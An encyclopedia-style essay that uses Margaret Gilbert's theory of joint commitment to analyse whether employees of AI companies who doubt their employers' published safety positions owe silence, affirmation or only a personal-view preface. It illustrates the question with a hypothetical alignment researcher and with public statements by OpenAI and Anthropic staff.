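# Employee dissent from AI companies' stated positions on safety, and the duty not to contradict one's group

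## Stated positions, private disbelief and the kinds of dissent

Some employees of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree with their employers' published views on how to build it safely. An employee may think that her company's safety methods will fail, or that it should not build its next model at all, while the company tells the public otherwise. Whether she then has a duty to stay silent in public is a question of ethics and partly of employment law. Staff at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now face this question in practice.

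Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful unreleased models can be safely released to the public. Mills drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Mills named none of the sources, some of whom were outside the two companies, so the report is good evidence that some employees hold these doubts but not of how many do.

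### How a company comes to have a position

A stated position is a claim or assumption about safety that a company presents as its own, whether or not its staff believe it. OpenAI's position on releasing models, which it calls iterative deployment, is to put each system into use, watch what goes wrong, and use that knowledge to build the next one. OpenAI explains its reasoning in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or beats people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a single jump. In that case, the only way to practise would be to treat current systems with far more caution than their power warrants, which is why the company at first held back GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, each with lessons for the next, and concludes that "deployment aids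 rather than opposes safety".

Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history in the post. He thought the position favoured releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI has since reaffirmed the position in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff using a long-running model internally saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and then restored limited access. It wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". An employee who doubted the position could see the same events as evidence against it, because the tests hadn't caught the problem before people started using the model.

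Anthropic has had to explain why people who think AI might be catastrophic should build it. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems", meaning the most capable ones, because the worst problems may appear only in systems near human ability and some safety techniques work only on large models. Anthropic also expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models can produce compelling evidence of it. The company concedes that such research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the strategy "a calculated bet" and defends it with an argument about rivals. It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave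 it to developers who care less about safety. An employee could accept the argument about research but doubt the one about rivals, or reject the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless.

These texts use "we", but it is seldom clear who that includes. Amanda Askell wrote most of the constitution, according to Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, three other named people made significant contributions, and many more helped. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, has the byline "Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, and OpenAI", which lists the company as an author alongside two of its leaders. Anthropic's 2023 text, which employees who joined later had no part in writing, sometimes moves from "we believe" to "many of us" or "most of us". A footnote in it mentions internal disagreement about how far to extrapolate from past jumps in capability.

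AI companies publish their positions on safety partly to explain their strategy to outsiders and partly for internal reasons. Anthropic observes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public set of safety goals, that many of the goals require people in different departments to coordinate across reporting lines. This need for coordination gives a company a reason to want one position even where its staff hold several.

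Companies also change their positions. An OpenAI employee who kept the company's older view of a single jump to AGI would have become a dissenter without changing her mind. In its post on safety and alignment, OpenAI says it is not certain that everything it believes is correct, and it asks for feedback from people "who may not agree with OpenAI's current position". If the company means this, it can hardly treat disagreement in itself as wrong. That leaves open whether an employee may express the disagreement in a newspaper.

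### Planning from an assumption one doubts

In a hypothetical case, a researcher belongs to a five-person team that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. The team based its plan for the year on the assumption that current alignment methods will work on the next generation of models, and the company has published a summary of the plan. She thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the assumption is true. A journalist who has read the summary calls her and asks whether the methods will work.

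Her credence in the assumption, meaning her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.2, so she disbelieves it. Philosophers disagree about how high a credence must be to count as belief, but nobody would set the threshold that low. Companies sometimes publish their own credences. In 2023, Anthropic gave a likelihood of more than 10% that developers would build broadly human-level AI within a decade.

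To accept a claim is to use it as a premise in planning, which a person can do without believing it. Belief depends on evidence, so the researcher cannot raise her credence to 0.9 just because the plan would run more smoothly if she did. But she can decide to accept the assumption for one purpose only. She may take it as given when she designs the team's experiments but not when a manager asks her whether to release the model.

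Why would she build a year's work on something she thinks will probably turn out false? Some made-up numbers show one reason. Suppose that improving the present methods is worth 100 units if they carry over to the next models and nothing if they don't. Suppose that searching for new methods is worth 10 units if the present ones fail and nothing otherwise. The expected value of each project is its payoff multiplied by the chance of the case in which it pays:

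- improving present methods: 0.2 × 100 = 20
- searching for new ones: 0.8 × 10 = 8

She does better to work on the present methods, even though she expects them to fail. Given how likely she thinks failure is, this holds as long as improving them would be worth more than four times as much as the search. If the search were worth 30 units, its expected value would be 24, which is more than that of improving the present methods, and she should want a different plan.

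She also has four colleagues, and if all five designed experiments around their private credences, their results would not fit together. The team therefore needs a working assumption, a claim it reasons and plans from whether or not its members believe it. The company can assign other people to the other possibilities. Anthropic describes its research as a portfolio spread over three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are already largely sufficient; in the intermediate one, safety takes a substantial scientific effort; in the pessimistic one, the problem is essentially unsolvable. The researcher's team has planned for the optimistic scenario, which is reasonable for one team even if most of its members expect another.

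People outside the companies also reason from premises they reject. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi strongly disagreed with several key assumptions in OpenAI's post but judged it a strong document given those assumptions.

The team's assumption goes further than anything OpenAI or Anthropic claims in the texts above. OpenAI writes that it is cautious about assuming "alignment by default" from current training methods. Anthropic's advice on the pessimistic scenario is to "always act under the assumption that we still may be in such a scenario" until the evidence rules it out. So an employee of either company who told a journalist that present methods will probably fail might contradict her team's plan without contradicting anything in these texts. In the invented case, the company has published the assumption, so the employee's doubt contradicts a stated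 position.

### Five things the researcher can do

Discussions of dissent often group different acts together. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin calls in quick succession for staff who object loudly inside the company, staff who sometimes quit and speak up in public, and journalists who dig up information the public has a right to know. An argument for or against one of these need not apply to the others.

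| Act | What the researcher does | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|
| Staying silent | Declines to answer the journalist | Nothing definite |
| Affirming the position | Tells the journalist that the methods will work | A false account of what she thinks |
| Objecting inside | Argues against the assumption in a team meeting or a memo to management | Nothing |
| Public dissent | Says openly that she disagrees, and perhaps gives her figure of one in five | Her opinion |
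| Disclosure | Gives the journalist unpublished test results, outside the company's approved channels | Confidential facts |

An employee can combine objecting inside the company with any of the other four responses, and many people who object inside stay silent outside. The table omits resignation because it changes her relationship with the company but doesn't determine whether she says nothing publicly or gives interviews.

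Affirming a position is easy to confuse with reporting it. If the researcher tells the journalist, "Our plan assumes that the methods will work," she truthfully reports the company's position without saying whether she agrees. If she says, "The methods will work," as her own view, she is lying, because she doesn't believe it.

Employees can also voice alarm without dissenting. Mills quotes a public post in which Anthropic's alignment lead warned that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The alignment lead was quoting an essay about pacing the frontier by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, so he was agreeing with his employer.

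Dissent and disclosure are harder to separate in practice. The researcher's opinion belongs to her and the test results are the company's confidential information, but the journalist wants her opinion because she has seen those results. If she says the methods will probably fail, a careful listener may infer that unpublished tests went badly, even though she has revealed no result. She can reduce this problem by giving reasons based on published work, if she has such reasons.

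In some disputes, the two sides disagree about whether employees were punished for dissent or for disclosure. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported on three former employees who say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Both accounts could be true, because a company might overlook a breach by a quiet employee and punish the same breach by an outspoken one. The anonymous sources in Mills's report who work at the companies did not dissent openly, because they withheld their names, but what they said about unreleased models probably included facts that their employers had not made public.

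### Why silence asks less than affirmation

Here, a duty of silence means a duty not to contradict the stated position in public, while a duty to affirm means a duty to assert that position when asked. When the journalist calls, the researcher can affirm the position, decline to answer or dissent. A duty to affirm would require the first option, whereas a duty of silence would rule out only the third. The duty of silence is therefore logically weaker, since affirming the position satisfies both duties, but declining to answer satisfies only the duty of silence.

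A duty to affirm a company's position, a duty not to contradict it publicly and a duty not to object internally need separate arguments. The objection that no employer can oblige a person to lie defeats the duty to affirm, at least for a researcher whose credence in the position is 0.2. It doesn't defeat the duty of silence, because she can decline to answer without saying anything false. A critic of that duty needs a further argument, for instance that outsiders have a claim to know what she thinks. Similarly, a company that shows its staff should not contradict it must still show that they should repeat what it says or stop objecting internally.

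In some settings, people may infer a position from an employee's silence or neutral wording. If the journalist has called all five members of the team and the other four have said yes, "no comment" from the fifth sounds like no. Or the company might send the researcher to present the plan at a conference, where she cannot easily avoid the subject. She can still report the assumption as an assumption, but an audience may think she endorses it. If she has a duty of silence, she would then have a good reason to ask the company to send someone else.

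### Where a duty of silence could come from

The clearest source of a duty not to contradict the company is the terms the researcher signed when she joined. What they forbid depends on their wording. A confidentiality clause would normally cover the test results but not her opinion. A non-disparagement agreement, under which a person promises not to criticise the company, might cover her opinion too. The company can release her from either, and courts may refuse to enforce them.

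Loyalty to an employer is the idea that people should not publicly work against a company while taking its salary, even if they have signed no agreement to that effect. The weak point of this idea in an AI company is that it may be unclear what employees should be loyal to. OpenAI, for example, describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. An employee who thinks a stated position endangers that mission can say she is being loyal by contradicting the position, and her managers can answer that she has mistaken her own judgement for the company's interest.

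The researcher has ordinary moral duties that she would have towards anybody, such as keeping promises and not harming people needlessly. If she told her colleagues that she would leave the press to the team leader, she made them a promise. If her remarks would wreck a colleague's project for no good purpose, she has a reason not to make them. But she may also have a moral reason to speak, since a person who thinks that others are in danger usually has some reason to tell them.

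Joint commitment is the least familiar of the four. According to the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, people who jointly commit to believe something as a body owe it to one another not to contradict it, whatever they privately think. If she is right, the researcher may owe her four teammates silence because the five of them settled on the plan together, even if her contract protects only confidential facts and she feels no loyalty to the company.

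## Joint commitment and the duty not to contradict the group

Margaret Gilbert's theory starts from how people ordinarily talk about groups. They say that a team believes it will win, or that a union believes management is being unreasonable, and seem to mean the group itself, not each person in it. In *Modelling collective belief* (1987), Gilbert asked what must be true for a group to believe something. Her later work, including *Life in Groups* (2023), explains group beliefs, emotions and actions in terms of what she calls joint commitment. The theory also has consequences for what members of a group may say.

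### What a group can believe when its members do not

Gilbert rejects the view that a group believes something when all or most of its members do. She calls such accounts summative because they add up what individuals think. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held this view. He wrote that to call the industrial working class determined to resist anti-union laws is to say that all or most industrial workers are determined to resist them.

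Żełaniec (2015), in *Augur Augurem Videns... Belief and Make-Believe in Social Life*, retells an example from Gilbert's 2014 book *Joint Commitment*. The members of a poetry discussion group conclude together that a poem is powerful. One of them doesn't find it all that good, but she nods with the others when the group decides, and the verdict stands as the group's view. A summative account still fits this case, since most members believe the verdict. But Gilbert thinks a group could reach a view in this way even if none of its members believed it.

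Gilbert and Pilchman give an everyday example in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*. Joe greets Karen with "Lovely day!" to be pleasant, and Karen agrees because she wants to be agreeable. They then run into Fred, who grumbles about the weather, and Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" Her statement seems right whatever she and Joe privately think.

Gilbert also considers two groups with the same members. In an example that Żełaniec reports, the same people form a court and a poetry group, and the two groups reach different verdicts on the merits of one poem. If a group's belief were the sum of its members' beliefs, the two groups would have to agree.

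These examples depend on what sounds natural to say. Quinton could answer that Karen was being polite and that nobody believed anything about the day. Gilbert also argues from how people behave once a group has a view. They think they are entitled to rebuke one another for denying it. If Joe now told Fred that the weather was dreadful, Karen could complain that he had just agreed with her. Merely having the same opinion doesn't explain this, since two strangers who both expect rain have no grounds for complaint if one of them changes his mind.

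### How a joint commitment comes into force

In 1987, Gilbert called her alternative the joint acceptance model. Since her book *On Social Facts* (1989), she has described it in terms of joint commitment. On this account, people collectively believe a claim exactly when they are jointly committed to believing it "as a body".

*Joint Commitment* (Gilbert, 2015) explains the idea by starting with a personal decision. Sophia decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way and criticises herself when she notices. Her decision committed her, even if she made it on a whim, so acting against it is a mistake unless she first changes her mind. She made this commitment alone and can cancel it alone. In a joint commitment, two or more people together impose one commitment on all of them. This differs from a set of matching personal decisions, because each person could cancel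 her own decision without asking the others.

Two people can create a joint commitment without writing anything down or using the word "commitment". Suppose Bob asks Lily, "Shall we dance?" and she says yes. Each has openly expressed readiness to be committed with the other, and this is common knowledge between them, meaning roughly that both know it and both know that the other knows. Gilbert holds that, in the basic case, this is enough to create the commitment.

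Suppose the researcher's team settled its plan at a meeting in January. The team leader said, "Our current methods will work on the next generation of models." Three colleagues said they agreed, and the researcher, who thought the chance of that was one in five, nodded. On Gilbert's account, the five are now jointly committed to believe as a body that the methods will work. The researcher's nod expressed her readiness to let the claim stand as the team's view, not a belief that it was true.

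On Gilbert's account, a person's reasons for going along with a view don't affect whether it becomes the group's belief. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (Townsend 2015) discusses her example of Roz, who thinks it is never justified for one country to take up arms against another. When Mark forcefully defends defensive war, Roz says "Yes, indeed" to avoid an argument. Either of them can now correctly say, "We believe that a defensive war is justifiable," even if Mark was arguing against his own view. Gilbert and Pilchman mention people who go along with a view to end the discussion or out of deference to someone powerful. Gilbert even argues that agreements made under coercion bind the parties.

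The researcher could have stayed out of the joint commitment by saying, "I'm not willing to call that our view." The other four might still have committed themselves without her. Gilbert also describes non-basic cases, in which the members of a group jointly commit to believe as a body whatever their leader says in a certain setting. They may then be committed to a view without knowing what it is. A company that wanted to bind its staff to a published position would need something like this, since most of them weren't present when the position was agreed.

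Members of a group believe something "as a body" by together imitating, in what they say and do, a single person who believes it. Gilbert doesn't think a group has a mind or experiences of its own. The researcher and her colleagues have committed themselves to talk and act, in the right settings, as if the five of them were one person who holds the belief.

### What the researcher owes, and to whom

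A party to a joint commitment doesn't owe anyone a change of mind. In another of Gilbert's examples, Doris is ill, and she and John have made a joint commitment to believe that she will get better. Neither has to believe it personally, which would be hard or impossible to do on purpose. Their obligations to each other mostly concern what they say. Neither should flatly announce in the other's presence that Doris will not recover.

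Townsend sets out the duties of group members that Gilbert described in 1987. Members need not pretend to hold the group's belief personally, but they must state it, rather than stay silent, when that is appropriate. They may not directly disagree with it without a preface such as "I personally do not believe ...". A member can meet these duties without lying. If the researcher says, "We on the team expect the methods to work," then on Gilbert's account she is reporting a collective belief that exists.

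How far the duty extends depends largely on the setting. Gilbert imagines a seminar whose members are jointly committed to believe that the idea of group rights is viable. They must express that belief at least in the seminar's sessions. If a friend later tells one of them that he doubts that group rights exist, she is presumably free to share her own opinion, even without a preface. The researcher has the same freedom over dinner with a friend. The journalist, however, called her because she belongs to the team and asked about the team's plan, so it is natural to treat her answer as a member's. Gilbert's examples still leave this open to argument, because a team that talked only about how to design experiments may never have had the press in mind.

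If the call is one of the relevant settings, her options look like this:

| What the researcher does | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|
| Goes on thinking that the chance is one in five | No; she never owed her colleagues a belief |
| Tells the journalist, "The team expects the methods to work" | No |
| Tells the journalist, "The methods will probably fail" | Yes |
| Tells the journalist, "Personally, I doubt that they will work" | No; she has marked the view as her own |
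| Declines to answer | Only if the occasion called for her to give the team's view |
| Says flatly in a team meeting that the methods will fail | Yes |
| Says the same to a friend over dinner | Presumably not |

The commitment can apply to actions as well as speech. Gilbert and Pilchman point out that people who collectively believe that smoking is bad have a reason not to smoke, whereas a collective belief in the big bang hardly affects what people do each day. The team's belief is about the methods it uses every day. If the researcher secretly designed her experiments on the assumption that those methods will fail, she would be acting against the commitment.

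She owes all this to her four colleagues, not to the journalist or the public, and she owes it to the company's managers only if they too are parties to the joint commitment. A press officer who reproached her would have to appeal to something else, such as her contract.

### Why the obligation is owed to particular people

In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert describes José and Marta walking to the bank together. If José suddenly stops, Marta is in a position to demand that he explain himself or keep walking, and to rebuke him for stopping. A bystander who sees this is not obviously in that position. Gilbert calls Marta's position standing, a kind of authority. For Gilbert, saying that José has an obligation to Marta to keep walking is equivalent to saying that he owes it to her, that she has a right against him to it, and that she has the standing to demand it.

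Her explanation is that Marta co-authored the commitment. Marta and José together decided how they both ought to act, so she can hold him to it when he goes against it. The researcher's colleagues could make the same claim about the view the five of them adopted in January. A scientist at a rival company who read the researcher's interview could think her foolish or disloyal, but he has no standing to hold her to the commitment because he had no part in making it.

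A person can have the standing to make a demand without being justified in making it. Marta may do better to ask José whether something is wrong. Similarly, a colleague might have the standing to rebuke the researcher for what she told the journalist and still be wrong to do it, for instance if she spoke because she feared that people would get hurt.

### Why Gilbert does not call it a moral duty

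Gilbert's main reason for thinking that the obligations of joint commitment are not moral requirements is that people can jointly commit to doing bad things. Suppose five people agree to hide a failed safety test. On her view, each has the standing to demand that the others keep quiet, although none of them should make that demand or give in to it. If these obligations were moral requirements, the wrongness of the plan would cancel them. Gilbert thinks they survive, but that people morally ought not to act on them. In a reply to the psychologist Michael Tomasello, she argued more cautiously that it is at best unclear whether understanding oneself to be jointly committed involves any specifically moral understanding.

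In an earlier paper, *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation* (1993), Gilbert analyses agreements as joint decisions. In one of her examples, Mike suggests that he walk the dog at three and that Jane feed it at five, and Jane says that's fine. Both know that they have an agreement. If an agreement existed only where there was a moral obligation to keep it, people would sometimes have to make delicate moral judgements before they could know whether they had agreed to anything. Gilbert finds this implausible, since making an agreement seems "a relatively simple business".

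This argument shows less than Gilbert needs. It suggests, plausibly, that an agreement can exist without a moral duty to keep it, but a critic can accept this and still say that such an agreement obliges nobody to do anything. Gilbert must then reply that the parties keep their standing to hold each other to the plan even when the plan is wrong, and people's intuitions about conspirators may differ.

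She describes the obligation as a reason on which a rational person acts, all else being equal, and which a mere wish to do something else does not outweigh. The researcher isn't free to contradict the team just because she would enjoy seeing her name in the newspaper.

### Ending the commitment, or speaking in spite of it

No party can cancel a joint commitment alone, so the researcher can end it only if all four colleagues agree. Parties can leave more easily if they have a background understanding that allows it. In one of Gilbert's examples, Patty and Fred fall into step on Fifth Avenue and understand that they are walking together only as long as it suits them both, so Patty can stop whenever she likes. A team could have a similar understanding, for instance that its view lapses once the first test results come in.

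Townsend quotes a case of Gilbert's that suggests how the researcher could end the joint commitment. An alliance of three states collectively believes that bombing a certain country will achieve its goal, though each state privately wants the bombing to stop. One delegate asks whether it is really going to work, a second says that it may well have the opposite effect, and the others eagerly approve, which gives the alliance a new belief. This seems to conflict with Gilbert's statement elsewhere that the parties should not call the group's belief into question. The best way to reconcile the two is probably to treat the delegate's question as a proposal that the group think again. The researcher could ask the same kind of question at a team meeting, but flatly announcing that the methods will fail would be a breach.

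Tossut (2015), in *On Acting Because of a Joint Commitment*, argues that it is never rational to ask for release from a joint commitment or to grant it. She uses a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if neither does, each gets 1; and if only one does, the cooperator loses 3 and the other gains 3. Suppose the players have jointly committed to cooperate. A player who thinks only of herself does best to defect without warning, because asking permission would put the other on guard. A player who thinks for the pair compares the totals: 4 if both cooperate, 2 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. Since the total is highest when both cooperate, she has no reason to release either player.

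Tossut assumes that people reason either purely for themselves or purely for the group. Gilbert has written that a joint commitment leaves a person's inclinations and judgement intact, though Tossut doubts that this fits the rest of Gilbert's theory. Tossut also assumes that the payoffs stay fixed, but they may change in a research team. Suppose bad test results cut the payoff for cooperating from 2 each to 0.5 each. The pair would then get a total of 1 by cooperating and 2 if both stopped. A player who cared only about the group would have good reason to propose ending the commitment, and the other would have good reason to agree.

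If her colleagues refuse, the researcher may still be right to speak. A review of Gilbert's book *A Theory of Political Obligation* (2006) explains that genuine obligations in Gilbert's sense are not always conclusive, and that another obligation may justify someone in not fulfilling them. Tossut quotes Gilbert as writing that breaking away from a collective action may be rationally required in some cases, at least permitted in others, and neither in the rest. If the company were about to release a model because it trusted the team's assumption, the researcher's reasons for speaking might easily outweigh what she owes the team.

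Even if other reasons outweighed the commitment, she would still be a party to it, and her colleagues could still ask her to account for what she did. So when there is time, she has a reason to ask for their concurrence before she talks to the journalist, even if she has already decided to speak regardless of their answer.

### Whether this is anything more than ordinary morality

The philosopher Seumas Miller doubts that the special obligations Gilbert describes exist. In a review of her book *Joint Commitment*, he accepts that people who act against their own decisions make a mistake, as Sophia did, but such a mistake violates nobody's rights. Gilbert's joint commitments are supposed to create rights and obligations that don't come from morality, friendship, law or convention, and Miller asks what kind of rights and obligations these could be.

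Miller thinks that where people have obligations to one another, something more familiar explains them. Gilbert describes Ned and Olive, who have agreed to walk to the top of a hill, although each has privately realised that they won't make it. She says they still share an intention because they are still jointly committed. Miller replies that they made an agreement, that agreements create moral obligations, and that joint commitment therefore isn't needed to explain them.

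Gilbert answers that the agreement is itself a joint commitment, so Miller has not found a rival explanation. She argues that people who make an agreement have the right to demand that the others keep it, whatever they agreed to do. In a good test case from Miller's own review, two thieves plan to rob a man in the street. One is to ask him for directions while the other takes his wallet, but the second thief is distracted by the victim's handsome face and forgets to take it. Miller says that the first thief may well criticise him, and explains this as criticism of an error. Gilbert would say that the second thief also let his partner down. The partner would probably complain of being let down, which favours Gilbert, but he may feel entitled to his accomplice's help without being entitled to it.

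Miller also offers a case of joint action without obligation. John and Mary are strangers in adjacent locked hotel rooms with no way to communicate. A machine in the wall between them will give each a chocolate bar if both insert their keys within five minutes, and both know this. If a fly distracts John and he doesn't insert his key, Mary will be irritated, but he has violated no obligation to her. In a second version, the machine is a bomb that can be defused only with both keys. John and Mary then do have obligations, but these are moral ones that come from the importance of saving their lives.

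The chocolate case is a problem for Gilbert's claim that all joint action involves joint commitment, unless she denies that John and Mary are really acting together. It doesn't count against a joint commitment among the five members of the researcher's team, because they expressed readiness to each other. John and Mary never did, so on Gilbert's own conditions they have no joint commitment. Miller also objects that telling someone you are ready to commit yourself is not yet committing yourself, and this objection does apply to the team. It is a fair point about a person who says, "I'm ready to agree to this." It seems weaker against Lily's yes to Bob, after which there is nothing left for them to do except dance.

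If Miller is right, any duty the researcher has not to contradict her colleagues must come from a promise to them or from harm that her remarks would do them. A nod at a planning meeting may amount to an agreement to do certain experiments without being a promise about what she tells newspapers. On Gilbert's view, she owes her colleagues something even if she promised nothing and her remarks hurt nobody. The two philosophers could still agree that she should speak if silence would put people in danger, since the obligation Gilbert describes is not a moral one and is unlikely to outweigh that danger.

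### Whether anyone can commit to a belief

Another objection is that people can't decide to believe something, so they can't commit to a belief. This doesn't affect what the researcher owes, because the commitment governs her words and actions and leaves her credence at 0.2. But some philosophers, whom Gilbert calls rejectionists, conclude that collective belief, as she describes it, isn't belief. Wray (2001) argues in *Collective belief and acceptance* that it is a kind of acceptance, which a group adopts as a means to its goals. This seems to fit the researcher's team and its working assumption.

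Gilbert and Pilchman reply that the relevant will is the group's, not its members', and that the rejectionists consider the wrong one. In one example, six strangers are sitting in a railway carriage. One says that it is too stuffy, and the others murmur their agreement. They now collectively believe it, but they weren't a group beforehand, so no group could have decided to believe it. Since acceptance requires a decision by whoever does the accepting, their collective belief can't be acceptance. A group also can't always believe something simply by deciding to. For example, Fran and Trudy agree that they need to believe that their future is bright, but they don't collectively believe it until one of them says that it is and the other agrees.

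The philosopher Raul Hakli answered that this extra step requires nothing special, so a group can form a belief at will. Gilbert and Pilchman grant that, if he is right, collective belief may be neither belief nor acceptance as philosophers define those terms for individuals. They see no reason why concepts made for individuals should fit groups.

Townsend instead proposes that a group believes p only when its members are jointly committed to p *as true*, having settled whether p is true. Suppose the members of a tobacco company jointly commit to believing as a body that smoking doesn't cause cancer, because the belief would be good for business. It seems strange to say that the company believes this, since its members asked whether the belief would be useful, not whether it is true. By Townsend's test, Roz and Mark have no collective belief about defensive war, and a research team that adopted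 an assumption only to coordinate its work has no collective belief about its methods.

Both sides of the dispute over the word "belief" agree that people make such commitments, and what the researcher owes comes from the commitment, whatever it is called. What the team committed itself to matters more to her than that dispute. Gilbert allows joint commitments to a plan as well as to a belief. Suppose that in January the team leader had said, "Let's plan on the current methods working," and the others had agreed. A single person can follow a plan while openly doubting its premise, so five people imitating such a person can do the same. The researcher would owe her colleagues the experiments, but telling the journalist that the methods will probably fail would not break her commitment to the team.

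## Disagreeing in one's own name while still employed

Even if the researcher's team committed itself in January to a belief, not just a plan, she can still tell the journalist what she thinks, as long as she makes clear that the opinion is her own. "The team expects the methods to work. Personally, I doubt it" contains two true statements, one about the group and one about her. On one view of what staff owe a company, an employee who speaks like this breaks no commitment to anyone. Gilbert's theory supports this view, though it may seem to demand silence.

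### What a personal-view preface changes

Gilbert's rule bars only direct disagreement without a preface. A later description of hers, from 2002, which Townsend quotes, helps explain why the preface matters. Each party must speak and act like one of "several mouthpieces of the body in question". A government's press secretary is such a mouthpiece. If she tells reporters at a briefing that a new tax will raise revenue, and tells her sister over lunch that it won't, she hasn't misreported the government's view to anybody, because her sister knows she is off duty. When listeners would otherwise assume she is on duty, she can use a preface to make clear that she is speaking for herself.

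Appeal courts similarly let a judge who loses a vote publish a dissent under her own name, while the ruling still stands. She is not usually seen as disloyal to the court. But a court usually publishes the vote too, so readers know how many judges supported the ruling. A company that publishes a position on safety rarely says how many of its staff agree with it, so one employee's preface may be the first sign that anyone disagrees.

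Even if the researcher can voice her doubts by adding the word "personally", her colleagues still gain something from the commitment, though it may seem little. She must report the team's view when the occasion calls for it and may not quietly run her experiments on the opposite assumption. Whether her colleagues can ask for more depends on what the five committed themselves to do. If they had jointly committed to persuading a regulator that the methods will work, her doubts would work against that aim however she labelled them, just as José would leave Marta on her own if he stopped walking, even "in a personal capacity". By contrast, a commitment to believe something as a body is largely about what people say on the group's behalf, so adding "personally" can make a difference.

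Gilbert's examples are also mostly conversations, where everyone who hears the opinion hears the preface too, whereas a journalist can print the opinion without the preface.

### Whose view listeners hear

Suppose the journalist calls the team leader instead, and he says, "Personally, I'd give the methods one chance in five." He has done what Gilbert's rule requires by saying "personally". The journalist may still write that the company's own alignment team doubts its methods, and with some reason. Most readers care more about whether the methods will work than about whose opinion they are reading, and the team leader's opinion is some of the best evidence they can get, because he proposed the assumption, has seen the results and directs the work. He has asked them not to treat his remark as an announcement, but he has given them no reason to think it less well informed.

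Speaking personally is harder for a chief executive whose staff have committed themselves to whatever view he announces, as in Gilbert's non-basic cases. If he tells an interviewer that he personally thinks the company should stop training new models, his staff have to work out whether he has just changed the company's position. His saying that the view is personal is evidence that he hasn't, but investors and rivals will probably plan for the possibility that he soon will.

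So a senior employee needs the preface more than a junior one but can rely on it less. This gives senior employees a reason to state the company's position alongside their own and to say exactly where the two differ. It doesn't follow that they must keep quiet, since their knowledge also makes their opinions worth hearing.

Another problem arises if the journalist reaches all five members of the team and each says, "Personally, I doubt it." Each member has kept within the rule. On Gilbert's account, the team still believes that the methods will work, because nobody has proposed giving up that view and the members haven't agreed to do so. Yet if the researcher now adds that the team expects the methods to work, the journalist can fairly ask who expects it, since every member has expressed doubt.

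The team can still use the view as a working assumption after five denials, because the experiments still fit together. But outsiders use a stated position to predict what the company will do and how safe its models are, and the view is now nearly useless for that. The team would do better to meet and agree on something its members can defend, such as "we are planning on the methods working, and most of us doubt that they will." There is no exact number of denials at which a position stops being informative. One doubter among five might just be eccentric, as might even twenty in a company of several thousand.

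### What serving staff wrote in September 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, and Samuel Marks, who leads the Cognitive Oversight team, then backed parts of what he had said while still working there, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

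Marks opened his thread on X by saying that he was posting in a personal capacity and not on behalf of Anthropic. He then wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers can nudge these systems towards better behaviour but have no reliable way to align them.

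Much of this is a factual claim about how worried his senior colleagues are, which Marks knows partly because he works with them. He makes clear in his preface that Anthropic didn't authorise the claim, but it is still as factual as a statement about the firm's revenue would be. If Anthropic had asked its staff to keep one another's views confidential, he would have been bound by that even when posting in a personal capacity.

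Hubinger began, without any general preface, by saying that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we" did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than the smartest people) and were not clearly on track to have one.

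The first "we" probably means people who build AI, since Hubinger was repeating a phrase from Coxon, who had written that "the people building AI earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The second comes straight after the company's name, and Nolan took it to mean Anthropic. Hubinger used the word "personally" only for the figure. In a follow-up that the Hindustan Times quoted in *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*, he called the risk from present models low. He worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and added that "we" had said this was happening faster than expected. This "we" must mean Anthropic, or at least people speaking for it.

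Neither man probably contradicted his employer on the main point. Anthropic has long treated it as possible that alignment is essentially unsolvable, and it calls its own strategy a bet. A lead researcher who says that the company has no plan yet for superintelligence is blunter than the company, but he isn't denying anything it has published about its strategy. Under Gilbert's rule, neither man clearly owed his colleagues a preface. Marks's preface still helped the public know whose claims they were reading.

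Staff at OpenAI spoke just as freely. An Agence France-Presse report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quotes three OpenAI safety researchers. On 10 September, Mikita Balesni wrote that he worked at OpenAI and that "i think AI is >10% likely to kill all humans". The next day, Tomek Korbak wrote, "I'm quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does," and added that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. Jasmine Wang wrote that it was hard to overstate the danger of speeding towards recursive self-improvement.

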